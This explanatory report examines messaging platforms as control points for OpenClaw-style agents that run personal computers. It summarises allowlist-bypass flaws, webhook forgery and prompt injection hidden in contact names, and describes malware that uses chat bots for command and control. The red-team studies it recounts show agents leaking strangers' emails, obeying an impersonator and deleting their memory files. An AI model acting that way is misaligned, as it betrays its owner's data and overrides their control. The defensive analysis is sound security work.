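# Messaging platforms as chokepoints for AI agents that control personal computers

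## How a chat message comes to operate a computer

A computer-controlling agent is software that uses a large language model to read messages and act on a computer by running commands, handling files or operating a web browser. Since late 2025, people have installed such agents on their own machines and sent them instructions through Telegram, WhatsApp, Discord, Slack and similar apps. The owner, meaning the person who installed the agent and whose computer and accounts it uses, can send an instruction from a phone and have a laptop at home carry it out.

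When an owner uses a phone to message an agent on their laptop, the message passes through the servers of a messaging company, which could block, delay, label or report it. The same servers will also carry messages from a stranger (anyone other than the owner or a person the owner has authorised) to an agent that can open private files and run programs. Messaging companies therefore look well placed to guard against the misuse of agents. Whether they are depends a good deal on which messages reach their servers, in what form, and how easily an owner could do without these companies.

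### OpenClaw and its relatives

The best-known agent of this kind is OpenClaw, an open-source program. Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) report in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* that it came out in November 2025 as Clawdbot, became Moltbot in January 2026 after a trademark dispute, and took its present name on January 29. Within weeks it had over 100,000 stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site where a star is roughly a bookmark. In *Security of OpenClaw Agents*, Wang, Ba and colleagues (2026) put the count above 330,000 a few months later. Stars measure interest rather than installations, so they don't show how many computers are under remote control. OpenClaw's notes for an October release, *v2026.10.1* (2026), list full backups and changes to chat among the additions.

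Suwansathit and colleagues divide the program into seven components. Channel adapters, one for each messaging platform, receive messages and send replies. A central gateway routes everything. An agent runtime prepares text for the language model and acts on the model's output, using a memory store and "skills", which are installable files of instructions. The model usually runs at an outside provider such as Anthropic or OpenAI, though an owner can use one on local hardware. The seventh component, a local execution process, has access to the computer's shell, the program that runs typed commands. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, one long-lived process manages all the chat connections, so "gateway" here includes the adapters and means the part that receives chat messages, checks the sender and passes the messages to the model.

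Several other agents now accept instructions the same way. Anthropic lets users of Claude Code, its coding agent, send it instructions from Telegram, Discord or iMessage while it runs on their own machine. The feature is still a research preview. Nous Research's *Messaging Gateway* describes Hermes Agent, which uses a single background process to connect to twenty services, including Telegram, WhatsApp, Microsoft Teams and email. Microsoft built Scout, an assistant for office workers, on OpenClaw's technology. Users talk to Scout in Teams, and a desktop app lets it use their browser and local resources. Scout launched on June 2, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Launches AI That Works Like an Executive Assistant* (2026).

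In September the start-up Rabbit followed with OS3, which puts a local agent on Windows, Mac and Linux computers and takes messages by Telegram and iMessage, according to TechSpot's *Rabbit launches OS3, an agentic AI platform for desktop, Telegram, and iMessage* (2026). OpenAI added texting in October. Pro subscribers can assign tasks to its Dot agent by iMessage or by RCS, the successor to SMS on Android phones, according to Priyadarshini's *OpenAI now lets you text your ChatGPT Dot agent* (2026). Users give Dot orders the same way as they do the other agents, whichever machine does the work.

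### One order, from phone to shell and back

Suppose an owner runs OpenClaw on a home computer, has connected it to Telegram, and sends the words "find the invoice and email it".

Telegram lets software send and receive messages through a bot API, an interface separate from the app that people use. To get access, the owner first registers a bot by chatting with BotFather, Telegram's own bot for this purpose, and receives a bot token. This secret string proves to Telegram that a program may act as the new bot. The owner pastes the token into OpenClaw's settings, and OpenClaw then includes it in the address of every request, as Telegram's API manual requires. Anyone who copies the token can also act as the bot.

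When the owner presses send, the logged-in app sends the text to Telegram's servers. Telegram puts it in a record called an "update", along with details of the chat and the sender, including a unique numeric user ID, a first name and, if set, a last name and username. Telegram confirms only which account sent the message. According to Telegram's *Bots FAQ*, a bot receives every message that users send it in private chats, so a message typed by a stranger would also produce an update. Telegram stores the update until the bot collects it, for up to 24 hours.

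OpenClaw collects the message by calling Telegram's getUpdates method. Telegram checks the token and returns the waiting updates, up to 100 at a time. Telegram and the home computer now both have the text.

The gateway on the computer checks the sender's numeric ID against its allowlist, the list of senders whose messages the agent will act on. According to *Telegram*, a guide in OpenClaw's documentation, the default for private chats is "pairing". A new sender is added to the list if the owner approves a code on the computer within an hour. The allowlist check is the only step that tests whether the sender is the owner, and researchers have found several ways around it. A message that passes joins a queue with a label for its conversation.

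The runtime then builds a prompt from the message, the earlier conversation and any instructions from installed skills. Unless the model runs locally, the runtime sends this prompt to the model's provider, so a second company can now read the message. This step relies on the owner's account with the provider and no longer on the Telegram ID.

The model can respond with a tool call, a structured request for the runtime to carry out an action, instead of an answer. For the invoice, it would probably start by searching the owner's folders. The runtime reads files itself, but shell commands go through the gateway to the local execution process. There, according to Suwansathit and colleagues, OpenClaw matches the command's text against a list of permitted commands, checks whether the owner has given approval, and then runs it. If the owner has set up a sandbox, a sealed-off environment, the command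 can run inside it. Otherwise it runs directly on the computer, with full access to files and processes. The result returns to the model, which issues another call to attach the file to an email and send it. The email goes through the owner's mail account and does not pass through Telegram.

Some commands need approval before they run, and users can give that approval by chat too. OpenClaw can post the request in the owner's private Telegram chat, with buttons for answering. It accepts answers only from accounts whose numeric IDs are on a separate list of approvers, and the request expires after 30 minutes by default. Claude Code can show its permission prompts in the terminal and the chat at the same time, and it acts on whichever answer comes first. Anthropic tells users to allow only senders they trust with that authority, since anyone who can reply through the channel can approve an action.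 A thief who takes over the owner's Telegram account therefore gains the owner's place on the allowlist and the power to approve commands.

The reply returns by the same route as the order. The gateway calls the bot API with the token, and Telegram delivers the reply to the phone. OpenClaw fixes this route in code, so the model cannot choose which platform carries the reply. While the agent works, OpenClaw by default also keeps a status message in the chat and edits it as the agent moves from one tool to the next. The message names the tools but omits the text of commands unless the owner turns that on. If the owner had wanted the invoice in the chat instead, the file itself would have passed through Telegram's servers, which accept files of up to 50 megabytes from bots.

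### Polling, webhooks and the closed port

Because of the way it collects its messages, the home computer in this example never accepts a connection from outside.

Telegram offers two ways to deliver messages to the computer, which its *Marvin's Marvellous Guide to All Things Webhook* labels pull and push. With polling, the pull method, the computer requests new messages from the platform. With a webhook, the push method, the owner registers a web address and the platform sends each message there as it arrives.

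With ordinary polling, most requests would find no new messages. OpenClaw uses the grammY software library for Telegram, and grammY's *Long Polling vs. Webhooks* explains the usual remedy, long polling. Telegram holds each request open until a message arrives and then replies at once, so delivery looks immediate to the person with the phone. If no message arrives within 30 seconds, the library by default drops the request and sends another.

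A webhook requires more setup than long polling. Its address must be reachable from the public internet over an encrypted web connection, which requires a certificate, and Telegram delivers only to four port numbers (a port is a numbered entry point for connections to a computer). Home routers usually block connections that begin outside the house but let through replies to requests that began inside. Long polling needs only those replies, so a computer behind an ordinary router can receive commands from anywhere in the world without a domain name, a public address or an open port. OpenClaw polls Telegram by default, and Anthropic's plugins for Telegram and Discord also poll. Anthropic's *Channels reference* describes the advantage as "No URL to expose".

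By default, OpenClaw's gateway listens for connections from its companion apps only at 127.0.0.1, an address that other machines cannot reach. An outsider who scans the owner's internet connection for open ports will not find it. Outsiders can still reach the machine through Telegram, because the computer keeps a request open at Telegram's servers. Anyone who can message the bot can put text into the reply, which the gateway then subjects to a sender check. This route needs no port open to the internet, which is also roughly why malware authors use chat bots to command infected computers.

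Polling also leaves the computer dependent on the platform. If Telegram rejects the token, OpenClaw receives an error and stops before polling. Only one program can poll with a given token at a time, and a second one causes conflict errors. Telegram stores updates for up to a day, so a command sent to a sleeping laptop stays on Telegram's servers until the laptop wakes, and the company could have hours to act on the message.

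### Three ways onto a platform

The Telegram bot in the example is an official bot account. Telegram issues the bot's token, records the account as a bot, and can revoke the token without affecting the owner's personal account. Discord bots work the same way.

In an office, the agent is more often a workplace app. HermesOS, a third-party blog on running Hermes Agent, describes the Slack connection as an app that uses OAuth, a standard that lets a user or company give a program limited access without sharing a password. Scout in Microsoft Teams is another example. Bloomberg reports that it appears on a company's email and calendar systems as if it were another employee, so both the person it works for and their colleagues can see it. The employer's administrators, as well as the platform, usually have some control over these apps, because they can decline to install them or limit what they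 may read.

OpenClaw reaches WhatsApp through a software library named Baileys, a connection that HermesOS lists as unofficial. An unofficial client logs in as an ordinary user account by imitating the platform's own app. It has no bot token, and the platform's records don't mark it as a bot, so it looks like another device on a personal account. Hermes Agent's Signal connection also runs through a linked phone number, using a command-line program. If the platform bans the account, the owner loses an account tied to a personal number rather than a throwaway bot.

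Apple's iMessage does not fit neatly into any of these. Claude Code's plugin reads the Messages database on the owner's computer, finds the owner's addresses there, and lets through any text the owner sends to themselves. The plugin has no bot account that Apple could revoke.

The choice of route also determines who can read the user's instructions. WhatsApp, Signal and iMessage use end-to-end encryption, which lets only the communicating endpoints read a message. An agent on such an account is an endpoint, so it can read every message, but the platform cannot. Messages to a Telegram bot lack this protection, and the company's servers put the text of each one into the update that the bot collects.

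### What the platform can see, and what it could stop

| Item | Can the platform see it? |
|---|---|
| Bot token | Yes, in every request from a Telegram bot; an unofficial client has none |
| Account numbers of sender and recipient | Yes |
| Times and sizes of messages and files | Yes |
| Internet address of the agent's computer | Yes, unless the owner routes the traffic through a proxy |
| Text of orders and replies | Yes for Telegram bots and most workplace apps; no under end-to-end encryption |
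| Commands the agent wants to run | Only if the agent posts them in a chat that the platform can read |
| Commands run, files opened, emails sent | No |

The data visible to the platform doesn't directly identify an agent that controls a computer. Telegram's account record has a field for whether an account is a bot, but none for whether the bot can run shell commands. A bot that reports the weather can poll Telegram in exactly the same way as one that controls a computer. Telegram would have to infer the difference from message text or patterns of use. When an agent uses an unofficial client on an end-to-end encrypted service, the platform can use only the patterns.

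A chokepoint is an intermediary that much of an activity must pass through and that can therefore restrict it. A messaging platform would be a strong chokepoint if agents had few other ways to receive orders, if it could tell harmful traffic from the rest, and if it could block that traffic without blocking much else. Telegram comes close for a single known bot, because every order to the bot crosses Telegram's servers and Telegram can end the traffic by refusing the bot's token, without affecting other users.

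Messaging platforms are much weaker chokepoints for agents as a class, because blocked users can easily move to another channel, which is known as displacement. Hermes Agent already connects to Matrix and Mattermost, which organisations can host on their own servers. An OpenClaw owner can avoid messaging companies altogether by reaching the gateway's own web chat through a virtual private network or an SSH tunnel, which are encrypted private connections between the owner's devices. This takes some technical skill and is less convenient than using an app already on the phone, which may deter a casual user but would hardly deter someone with a reason to persist.

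An outsider who wants to send orders to a particular agent by chat has less choice than its owner, because the outsider can use only the channels the owner has connected and cannot open another if the platform shuts them. The same platform may therefore be a fairly strong chokepoint against an outsider who uses chat but a weak one against a determined owner. Outsiders can also use prompt injection, which means placing text where a model will read it so that the model treats it as an instruction. The text can sit on a web page that the agent opens while working, and no messaging company carries that page. Security advisories count flaws rather than attacks, but they show that many of the software's flaws also lie outside its chat component. Of the 470 advisories that Suwansathit and colleagues collected for OpenClaw from January 31 to April 15, 2026, 119 concerned the part that takes in chat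 messages, and the rest, about three quarters, concerned other parts of the program.

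## How strangers reach the agent

A stranger who wants to influence someone else's agent can message it directly, join a group chat it belongs to, impersonate someone on its allowlist, or put text in something it will read. Of these routes, the messaging platform has the most control over direct messages, because it decides who can message whom.

### Who can write to the bot

Telegram is the most open of the main platforms. A Telegram bot has a public username, and any account holder who finds or guesses it can message the bot. On Discord, people normally have to share a server (a Discord community) with a bot before they can message it privately, so a bot in a large public server is much easier to reach than one in its owner's private server. A Slack app is available only in the workspaces that installed it, so the people who can message it are mostly colleagues and invited guests. Microsoft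 Teams is similar, though an organisation can open it to outsiders.

On WhatsApp, the agent uses the owner's account, so anyone who has the owner's phone number can write to it, including a delivery driver or a fraudster with a leaked list of numbers. Strangers can reach Signal and iMessage accounts in much the same way. A platform can't easily stop strangers from reaching the agent, because a message to the agent looks exactly like a message to the owner.

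On all these services, the gateway still decides whether a delivered message goes any further.

### Pairing codes and allowlists

OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists* describes four settings for private messages. "Disabled" ignores them all. "Allowlist" admits only listed senders. "Open" admits anyone, but only if the owner also adds an asterisk, meaning any sender, to the allowlist. On Telegram, any account that finds the bot's username can then command it. "Pairing", the default, works like an allowlist that people can apply to join.

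With pairing, the gateway withholds an unknown sender's message from the model and replies with an eight-character code. The owner uses the code to match a request on the computer to a person, for example a friend who reads it out over the phone. Any stranger can get a code by writing to the bot, but can do nothing with it unless the owner approves the request. The weak point is the owner's judgement, because an impostor can also send the owner a code and ask for approval. OpenClaw holds at most three pending requests for each connected account and ignores further ones until a place comes free. This prevents a flood of requests, though a stranger with three accounts could keep a real friend waiting.

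The first approval can grant more than the owner intends. According to OpenClaw's *Pairing*, if the owner approves someone from the command line before the program has a "command owner", that person becomes the command owner and can change the configuration, restart the gateway and approve commands. Someone who tests a new bot by approving a friend first would give the friend those powers. The graphical control panel offers the role as a separate choice, and later approvals give access to private messages only.

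Everyone who can message an agent with tools shares its authority to use them, according to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*. Commands on the owner's computer run without approval prompts by default, so the approval buttons in chat protect only owners who have turned approvals on. OpenClaw also puts all private chats into one continuing conversation unless the owner separates them, so a second approved person might get the agent to repeat what the owner told it.

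For a bot with one owner, OpenClaw's *Telegram access control* recommends a fixed allowlist with the owner's numeric account ID instead of pairing. A stranger who writes to a bot set up this way doesn't get a pairing code.

### Sharing a group with the agent

OpenClaw's *Groups* sets out stricter default rules for groups. The agent ignores a group until the owner lists it, ignores members not on the list of permitted senders, and usually acts only when someone mentions it by name. Since a February release, approval for private messages has not carried over to groups.

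These rules control who can start a task, but other members' words can still reach the model. If a stranger posts a message in a permitted group and the owner replies to it, asking the agent to deal with it, the gateway by default passes on the quoted message along with the owner's request. The same applies to thread history and forwarded text. The contextVisibility setting can limit this material to approved senders.

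Anyone in a group chat can put text in front of the model and wait for an approved member to call on it. OpenClaw's maintainers treat reports that show only this behaviour as suggestions for hardening, not as security flaws. They have a practical reason, since an agent that sees only its owner's messages can't summarise a group discussion.

An owner can also let every member of a group give the agent orders, which the maintainers consider normal for a private room of people who trust each other. For more public groups, they describe a set-up, which the owner has to turn on, that gives private chats full use of the computer but runs group chats in a sandbox without access to the computer's files.

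### Passing as an approved sender

An allowlist is only as reliable as the gateway's method of identifying senders. Of the 470 advisories that Suwansathit and colleagues collected, 119 (25.3%) are about incoming chat messages. They form the second-largest group, after the 121 about the gateway's own connection interface.

The count partly reflects how hard people were looking for flaws. In *State of the Claw*, a talk from when the project was five months old, OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, said he had received 1,142 advisories and published about 469, and that many reports appeared to come from AI agents. The code changes that fixed the flaws are better evidence than the total because they show what the program used to accept.

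Suwansathit and colleagues closely examined a smaller set, the 35 chat-layer advisories in a February snapshot of 190. Thirteen describe ways around an allowlist, ten describe failures to authenticate incoming requests, and twelve describe credential leaks or content injection. This breakdown may not hold for the later 119.

The allowlist flaws came from confusing two kinds of identity. A Telegram account has a permanent numeric ID, but its user can change or give up a username such as @alice. OpenClaw used to check the allowlist for the sender's numeric ID and, if it wasn't there, for the sender's username.

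Suppose an owner put "@alice" on the list to admit a friend. Alice later gives up the username, and a stranger registers it. When the stranger writes to the bot, their number matches nothing on the list, but their username matches "@alice", so the gateway admits the message. If the owner had listed Alice's number instead, the gateway would have rejected the message, because the number stays with her account.

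OpenClaw's developers fixed the flaw by removing the username comparison. They reversed an automated test that had required the program to admit group members by username, so the program now passes only if it blocks them. To avoid locking out legitimate users, they added a repair command that looks up each listed username on Telegram and replaces it with the account's number.

However, the repair can find only the account that holds the username when the repair runs. If Alice had already lost her username to a stranger, the repair would write the stranger's number into the list and make the mistake permanent. An owner with old entries would do better to confirm each number with the person it should belong to.

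On Nextcloud Talk, a chat service that organisations can host themselves, OpenClaw accepted a match on the display name. Any user could change theirs, so a stranger on the same service could become "alice" in a few seconds, without waiting for the name to come free. Similar flaws affected other platforms, including Google Chat, Feishu, Discord, Matrix and iMessage. Suwansathit and colleagues blame the program's structure, in which each platform's adapter had its own identity check. They argue that one shared check would have prevented all thirteen bypasses.

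VPNCentral's *Five OpenClaw Flaws Let Attackers Hijack Trusted AI Agent Access* reports the same mistake in the adapters for Slack, Discord, Matrix, Zalo and Microsoft Teams, after the Telegram fix. The gateway might check permanent IDs while running, but at start-up it converted names on the allowlist into IDs, so an attacker who took an approved person's display name before a restart could get their own ID onto the list. OpenClaw's current group settings still let an owner assign tools by username or display name, so a careless owner could recreate the problem.

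Permanent IDs don't help if the whole message is forged. Anyone who knows a webhook's public address can send a request to it, so platforms sign their requests with a code computed from the message and a shared secret. In the ten authentication failures, OpenClaw accepted requests without properly checking this signature, which could let a stranger send a message under an approved sender's ID. One of the failures, involving the telephone and text service Twilio, was an option that the manual described as "less secure".

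The fixes made the signature check mandatory. Suwansathit and colleagues list Discord among the affected platforms, but its inclusion may be open to dispute, because OpenClaw's maintainers now close Discord webhook reports that concern incoming paths the program doesn't have. Polling, OpenClaw's default on Telegram, avoids this type of forgery because it leaves no public address that could receive forged messages.

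The remaining twelve advisories include cases of bot tokens being written into log files. Someone who finds a Telegram token can collect messages meant for the bot, including the owner's orders. They can't use it to send orders as the owner, because Telegram fills in the sender's ID.

### Twenty researchers on Discord

An attacker doesn't need a software flaw if the agent obeys strangers. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues tested this in February 2026 with six OpenClaw agents. Each agent had its own virtual machine with unrestricted shell access, an email account and access to a Discord server that people other than its owner could use. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

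One researcher, who was not the agent's owner, told the agent that an email had gone missing. He rejected its suggestions, accused it of a breach of privacy and said time was running out. Then he asked for a table of every email since the previous day, saying he could search a list faster. The agent returned 124 records with senders' addresses and subject lines, most of them unrelated to him. When he asked for the contents, it supplied the text of nine unrelated emails.

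Another agent refused a direct request for a social security number that was in an email. When asked for the whole email instead, it handed over the number along with bank and medical details. The agents refused some other requests, such as one to transfer their configuration files. Their refusals seem to have depended more on whether a request looked suspicious than on whether the person had a right to the information.

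In the impersonation test, a researcher changed their Discord display name to "Chris", the name of the agent's owner. In their existing channel, the agent noticed that the user ID had not changed and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same name. There the agent accepted them as Chris, deleted the files that held its memory and instructions, and reassigned administrative access.

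Discord's ID for the researcher was the same in both channels, but the model had the earlier conversation to compare it with only in the first. In the second, it had just a familiar name and a plausible tone. Shapira and colleagues suggest adding the owner's permanent ID to the agent's standing instructions. This would help, but the model would still have to check the sender's ID against it every time, whereas a check in the gateway's code returns the same result in every channel.

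Strangers could also waste the owner's resources without taking anything. One sent emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each, and the mail server stopped working normally after the tenth. Another got two agents to reply to each other for about an hour.

The study shows that these failures can happen, but Shapira and colleagues did not design it to estimate how often they do. They chose their own attacks and reported selected cases, including some that failed.

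Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, tested twelve harmful scenarios on an OpenClaw agent with live Gmail and Stripe accounts. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent acted without asking for confirmation. The success rate ranged from 10.0% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 36.7% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the researchers first planted false material in the agent's stored memory, identity files or skills, the average across four models rose to between 64% and 74%, depending on the type of file. The test system sent its prompts through Telegram to an agent that accepted them, so these rates apply to text that has already reached the model and don't measure a stranger's chance of getting it there.

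### The single-owner defence

OpenClaw's maintainers respond to experiments like the one on Discord by saying that the software was never meant for such use. The February 26 version of OpenClaw's *Security* (2026) assumes "one trusted operator boundary per gateway" and a single user. It warns that the program does not protect hostile users of one agent from each other. Steinberger argues that a personal agent should take instructions only from its owner and that an agent in a group chat should run in a sandbox. He objects to demonstrations that ignore this advice or give the agent extra privileges.

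The defence is fairly strong against *Agents of Chaos*. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they did not follow OpenClaw's security recommendations and that the project advises against giving untrusted people direct access to channels like Discord. With today's default settings, a stranger who asked for the emails in a private chat would have received a pairing code. The study is better evidence about owners who let strangers in than about cautious owners.

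The allowlist flaws are harder to blame on owners, because they affected people who had restricted access as advised. An owner whose list held only their own Telegram username ran little risk, since a stranger could take the name only if the owner gave it up. On Nextcloud Talk, even an owner who allowed only themselves was exposed, because a stranger could copy their display name. These flaws were faults in the software, and the maintainers fixed them as such.

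OpenClaw has also broadened its description of the intended user. In May, it still described a "single-user, personal-assistant model". By July, its guidance covered a single operator or a team whose members trust each other, and listed group chats among the supported uses. The maintainers still rule out sharing an agent with hostile users, but every extra team member adds an account that a thief could steal or a fraudster could imitate.

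OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* acknowledges that hostile instructions can arrive in web pages, emails and attachments even if a sender check ensures that only the owner can message the bot.

### Text the owner passes on

In *Compromise OpenClaw with Prompt Injections in Message Objects* (June 2026), the security company Imperva showed how a stranger can reach an agent through its owner. The attacker puts an instruction into a contact's name or a location's label and sends the item to the owner. The chat app shows only the start of a long name, so the owner sees nothing odd. The owner then forwards the contact to the agent, perhaps to have it look up the business.

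The message now comes from the owner's account and passes every sender check. OpenClaw inserted the contact's name directly into the prompt, where the model could not reliably distinguish it from the owner's words. In Imperva's tests with a Gemini model, the agent downloaded and ran a harmless test script. The same trick worked with a contact file and a shared location, but an instruction hidden in an image failed. Imperva suggests that models have had more training against attacks in images than in unusual objects such as contacts and locations.

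OpenClaw's version 2026.4.23 moved these fields from the main text into a separate section marked as untrusted. Such marking appears to help, as Steinberger says that stronger models have become better at handling text from websites and emails when the program identifies it as untrusted. It doesn't fully solve the problem, because the model still reads the text and could act on it. Imperva also found similar weaknesses in other assistants.

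The reported success rate of such attacks depends heavily on what researchers count as a success. OpenClaw's maintainers cite a public contest with 272,000 attacks, in which 0.5% of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user, a stricter test than Wang, Tu and colleagues used. The maintainers also cite success rates above 80% against leading defences once human attackers adapt to those defences.

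Even a 0.5% success rate matters if the attacker can keep trying. At that rate, about 140 independent attempts would give the attacker an even chance of succeeding at least once. A stranger who can message the agent directly might make that many in an afternoon, while one who needs the owner to forward each message would get only a few. Sender checks therefore help against prompt injection by limiting the number of attempts.

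Some content from strangers reaches the agent without passing through a chat. Suwansathit and colleagues describe a skill on OpenClaw's public registry that claimed to provide financial data. Its instructions led the agent to tell the owner to install a supposedly necessary program, which was malware. Because the owner would run the program, restrictions on the agent's commands would not apply. A successful injection can also open a new chat route to the agent, as the security company Zenity showed by connecting an agent to a bot under an attacker's control.

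### What a platform could prevent

Platforms had already supplied what OpenClaw needed to avoid most of the 35 flaws in the February snapshot. According to Suwansathit and colleagues, every platform affected by the allowlist bypasses documents which sender details are permanent. The missing signature checks also needed no new technology. A law requiring platforms to provide stable identities would therefore add little to what these companies already do, and it would not make an agent's developers use those identities.

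A platform could still add its own barrier. If Telegram delivered messages to a bot only from accounts its owner had named, the stranger who acquired @alice would never reach the gateway, provided Telegram matched accounts by numeric ID rather than username. The barrier would hold even if the agent's software failed to check senders correctly. It would suit a personal bot, but it would have to be optional because customer-service bots need to hear from strangers.

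| Way in | What the platform could do | What the agent's software must do |
|---|---|---|
| Writing to a public bot | Deliver only messages from accounts the owner has named | Check the sender of every message it receives |
| Taking over an old username | Retire usernames instead of reissuing them | Compare permanent account IDs |
| Copying a display name | Very little, since many people share names | Ignore display names when granting access |
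| Forging a webhook delivery | Sign every delivery | Reject any delivery without a valid signature |
| Stealing an approved person's account | Secure logins and warn of new devices | Require approval outside the chat for dangerous commands |
| Posting in a shared group | Let administrators control who joins | Filter or isolate text from unapproved members |
| Hiding instructions in a contact or location | Limit the length of fields and show them in full | Separate the fields from the owner's words and restrict what the agent can do |
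| Planting text in a web page or skill | Nothing, unless the link or file passes through the chat | Limit the agent's tools and run risky tasks in a sandbox |

Platforms have the most influence in the rows that depend on accounts and the least in those that depend on what the model reads. End-to-end encryption limits them further. WhatsApp's servers can't inspect a contact card for hidden instructions, so any check would have to run in the app on the sender's or the owner's phone. An attacker could skip the sender's check by using an unofficial client, so the owner's app is the last place where the messaging company could catch the card before the owner forwards it.

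## Chat bots as a command channel for malware

Malware authors can control a victim's computer through a chat platform without hijacking an agent that the owner installed. They trick the victim into running a program that collects orders from the platform and carries them out, much as OpenClaw does for its owner. This is a form of command and control (C2), the channel through which an attacker sends orders to compromised computers and receives data from them. Attackers used chat platforms for C2 years before people began to install computer-controlling agents, so the platforms have some experience dealing with it.

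### Why attackers use a chat company's servers

Conventionally, the attacker rents or breaks into a server, often registers a domain name for it, and writes malware that connects to it. This costs money and leaves traces, and defenders who discover the server's address can block it.

With a chat platform, the attacker only has to open an account, register a bot and put the bot token in the malware. Once the malware is running on a victim's computer, it keeps checking the platform for new messages. The attacker types a command into a chat, and the malware retrieves it, runs it and posts the result. Home routers let this traffic through for the same reason they let an owner's agent poll the platform.

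*How Cybercriminals Can Abuse Chat Platform APIs as C&C Infrastructures* (Hilt and Remorin, 2017) reports on a year and a half of research into this method for the security company Trend Micro. Hilt and Remorin built a working control program on Slack that opened a channel named after each test machine and waited there for commands. An operator could list folders, run system commands, take screenshots and copy files without needing a server, because Slack stored the commands and the results.

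The traffic was hard to tell from normal use because the program connected to the same domain as the ordinary Slack app and used the same kind of encrypted connection. A company that blocked the domain would also have cut off its own staff from Slack.

Telegram is easier to block selectively. Hilt and Remorin found that its bot API had a different address from the apps that people use, so a company could block bots and still let employees chat. Azerbaijan's computer emergency centre, in *Telegram Bot API exploited in multi-stage cyberattack against government institutions*, advises officials to investigate bot API traffic from workstations that have no reason to use Telegram. Blocking the bot API's address would also stop an employee's OpenClaw agent and any harmless bot that sends alerts. On home networks, where many agents run, usually nobody is watching for such traffic.

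The security company Recorded Future (2023) analyzed more than 400 malware families and found that at least a quarter abused legitimate online services in some way, according to CyberScoop's *Hackers are increasingly hiding within services such as Slack and Trello*. Recorded Future counted 30 families that used messaging apps and 43 that used cloud storage such as Google Drive. Telegram accounted for 66.7% of the messaging cases and Discord for 27.8%. In Datadog Security Labs' *From IRC to instant messaging*, about 15.7% of 1,397 malicious software packages used chat platforms for command and control or to deliver more malware. These figures count malicious programs, so they don't show how many computers are controlled through chat.

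Telegram's large share is a little surprising, because Hilt and Remorin thought it had the best deterrent, a requirement for a valid phone number, while Slack and Discord accepted throwaway email addresses. However, an attacker with one registered Telegram account can create a bot without another phone number. Attackers still use this method. The security company NVISO reports four separate intrusion attempts involving Telegram between the start of October and mid-December 2025 in *The Detection & Response Chronicles* (2025).

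### Early malware on Telegram and Discord

Attackers had long controlled infected computers through Internet Relay Chat, an older chat system, but by 2017 most companies blocked it. Hilt and Remorin found no outright malicious activity on Slack at the time, but they described two pieces of malware that used Telegram. TeleCrypt, ransomware that appeared in November 2016, used a bot to send its operator the name of each newly infected machine and information needed for decryption. TeleBots, which they linked to the destructive KillDisk malware, also let its operator run shell commands on the victim's machine by typing them in Telegram, and receive files in the chat.

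On Discord, thieves used malware and webhooks to steal from players of the online game Roblox. A Discord webhook can serve as an address that lets an outside program post to a channel, the opposite direction from the Telegram webhooks described earlier. The malware used one to post the cookies that kept players logged in, which would let a thief into their accounts. The thieves could receive stolen data this way but could not send commands to the malware. Discord deactivated all the malicious webhooks as soon as it learned of the findings.

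Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, later studied two Android programs that targeted mostly Iranians. Both posed as useful apps, such as one that claimed to count views of a user's Telegram profile. The older program, IRRAT, took orders from a Telegram bot but uploaded stolen contacts, text messages and photos to other servers. Many of its orders included a phone's unique hardware number, so an operator could use one bot to control many phones individually.

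The newer program, TeleRAT, also sent the stolen files through Telegram. It checked for commands every 4.6 seconds and could copy messages, record sound and take pictures. Because the infected phone no longer contacted a suspicious upload server, defenders could not detect it by watching for known malicious addresses. Unit 42 identified 2,293 victims of the two programs, 82% of them with Iranian phone numbers. This was probably an undercount, because it covered only the infrastructure the researchers had found.

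### The FBI's alert on Iranian state malware

SC Media's *Iran-backed Handala uses Telegram for C2 to push malware, FBI says* reports that on March 20, 2026, the FBI issued an alert about malware controlled through Telegram bots. The FBI attributed the malware to hackers working for Iran's Ministry of Intelligence and Security, who targeted Iranian dissidents, journalists opposed to the government and members of opposition groups around the world. According to the alert's text in HSToday's *Iranian Cyber Actors Using Telegram for Malware Delivery, FBI FLASH Warns*, the hackers had been infecting Windows computers with versions of the malware since the fall of 2023.

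The attack began when a hacker, posing as someone the victim knew or as technical support for a social media platform, persuaded the victim to accept a file. The file looked like a familiar program, such as the password manager KeePass or Telegram itself. The FBI thought the hackers had probably researched their victims first, because the disguise seemed to fit each person's habits.

The file installed a second program, which connected the computer to a Telegram bot and let the hackers take screenshots and copy files. The alert, as quoted in Security Affairs' *Iran-linked actors use Telegram as C2 in malware attacks on dissidents*, describes two-way communication with api.telegram.org, the general address of Telegram's bot API, which legitimate bots also use.

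In July 2025, an online group called Handala Hack claimed to have hacked several critics of the Iranian government and leaked their information. The FBI believes that some of that information was stolen using this malware.

Telegram spokesperson Remi Vaughn said in CyberScoop's *FBI: Iranian hackers targeting opponents with Telegram malware* that there was "nothing unique about the use of Telegram to control software", since attackers can also use other messengers, email or direct connections. Vaughn added that moderators routinely remove accounts involved with malware.

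Vaughn is right that attackers have alternatives, but malware they have already installed has fewer. If a copy can use only one bot and Telegram closes that bot, the copy stops receiving orders until the attacker finds another way to reach the computer. Closing the bot would therefore help current victims even if the attacker used a different service for the next ones. Routine removals evidently hadn't ended this campaign, though, because the FBI was still warning of activity more than two years after it began.

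### How Slack shut out the SLUB malware

Slack's response to a spying program called SLUB is better documented. Trend Micro discovered the program in early 2019 and described it in *New SLUB Backdoor Uses GitHub, Communicates via Slack*. The attackers planted code in a website to infect visitors whose computers had an unpatched Windows flaw. SLUB then read its orders from a page on GitHub and posted the results to a private Slack channel. Every infected computer read the same page, so the attackers couldn't give different victims different orders. When they wanted a file, SLUB uploaded it to a file-sharing site and posted only the link on Slack.

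The attackers set up their GitHub account and Slack workspace on February 19 and 20, and the first victims appeared on February 27. After Trend Micro reported the workspace, Slack shut it down for breaking its terms of service. GitHub also removed the attackers' files. Trend Micro says this effectively cut the attackers off from their malware.

By the end of May, the attackers were using a new version that relied only on Slack. According to SecurityWeek's *SLUB Backdoor Spreads via Newly Patched Vulnerability*, it used two free workspaces and created a separate channel for each infected computer. An operator could now control a single machine by pinning a message in its channel. Slack closed these workspaces too after learning of them.

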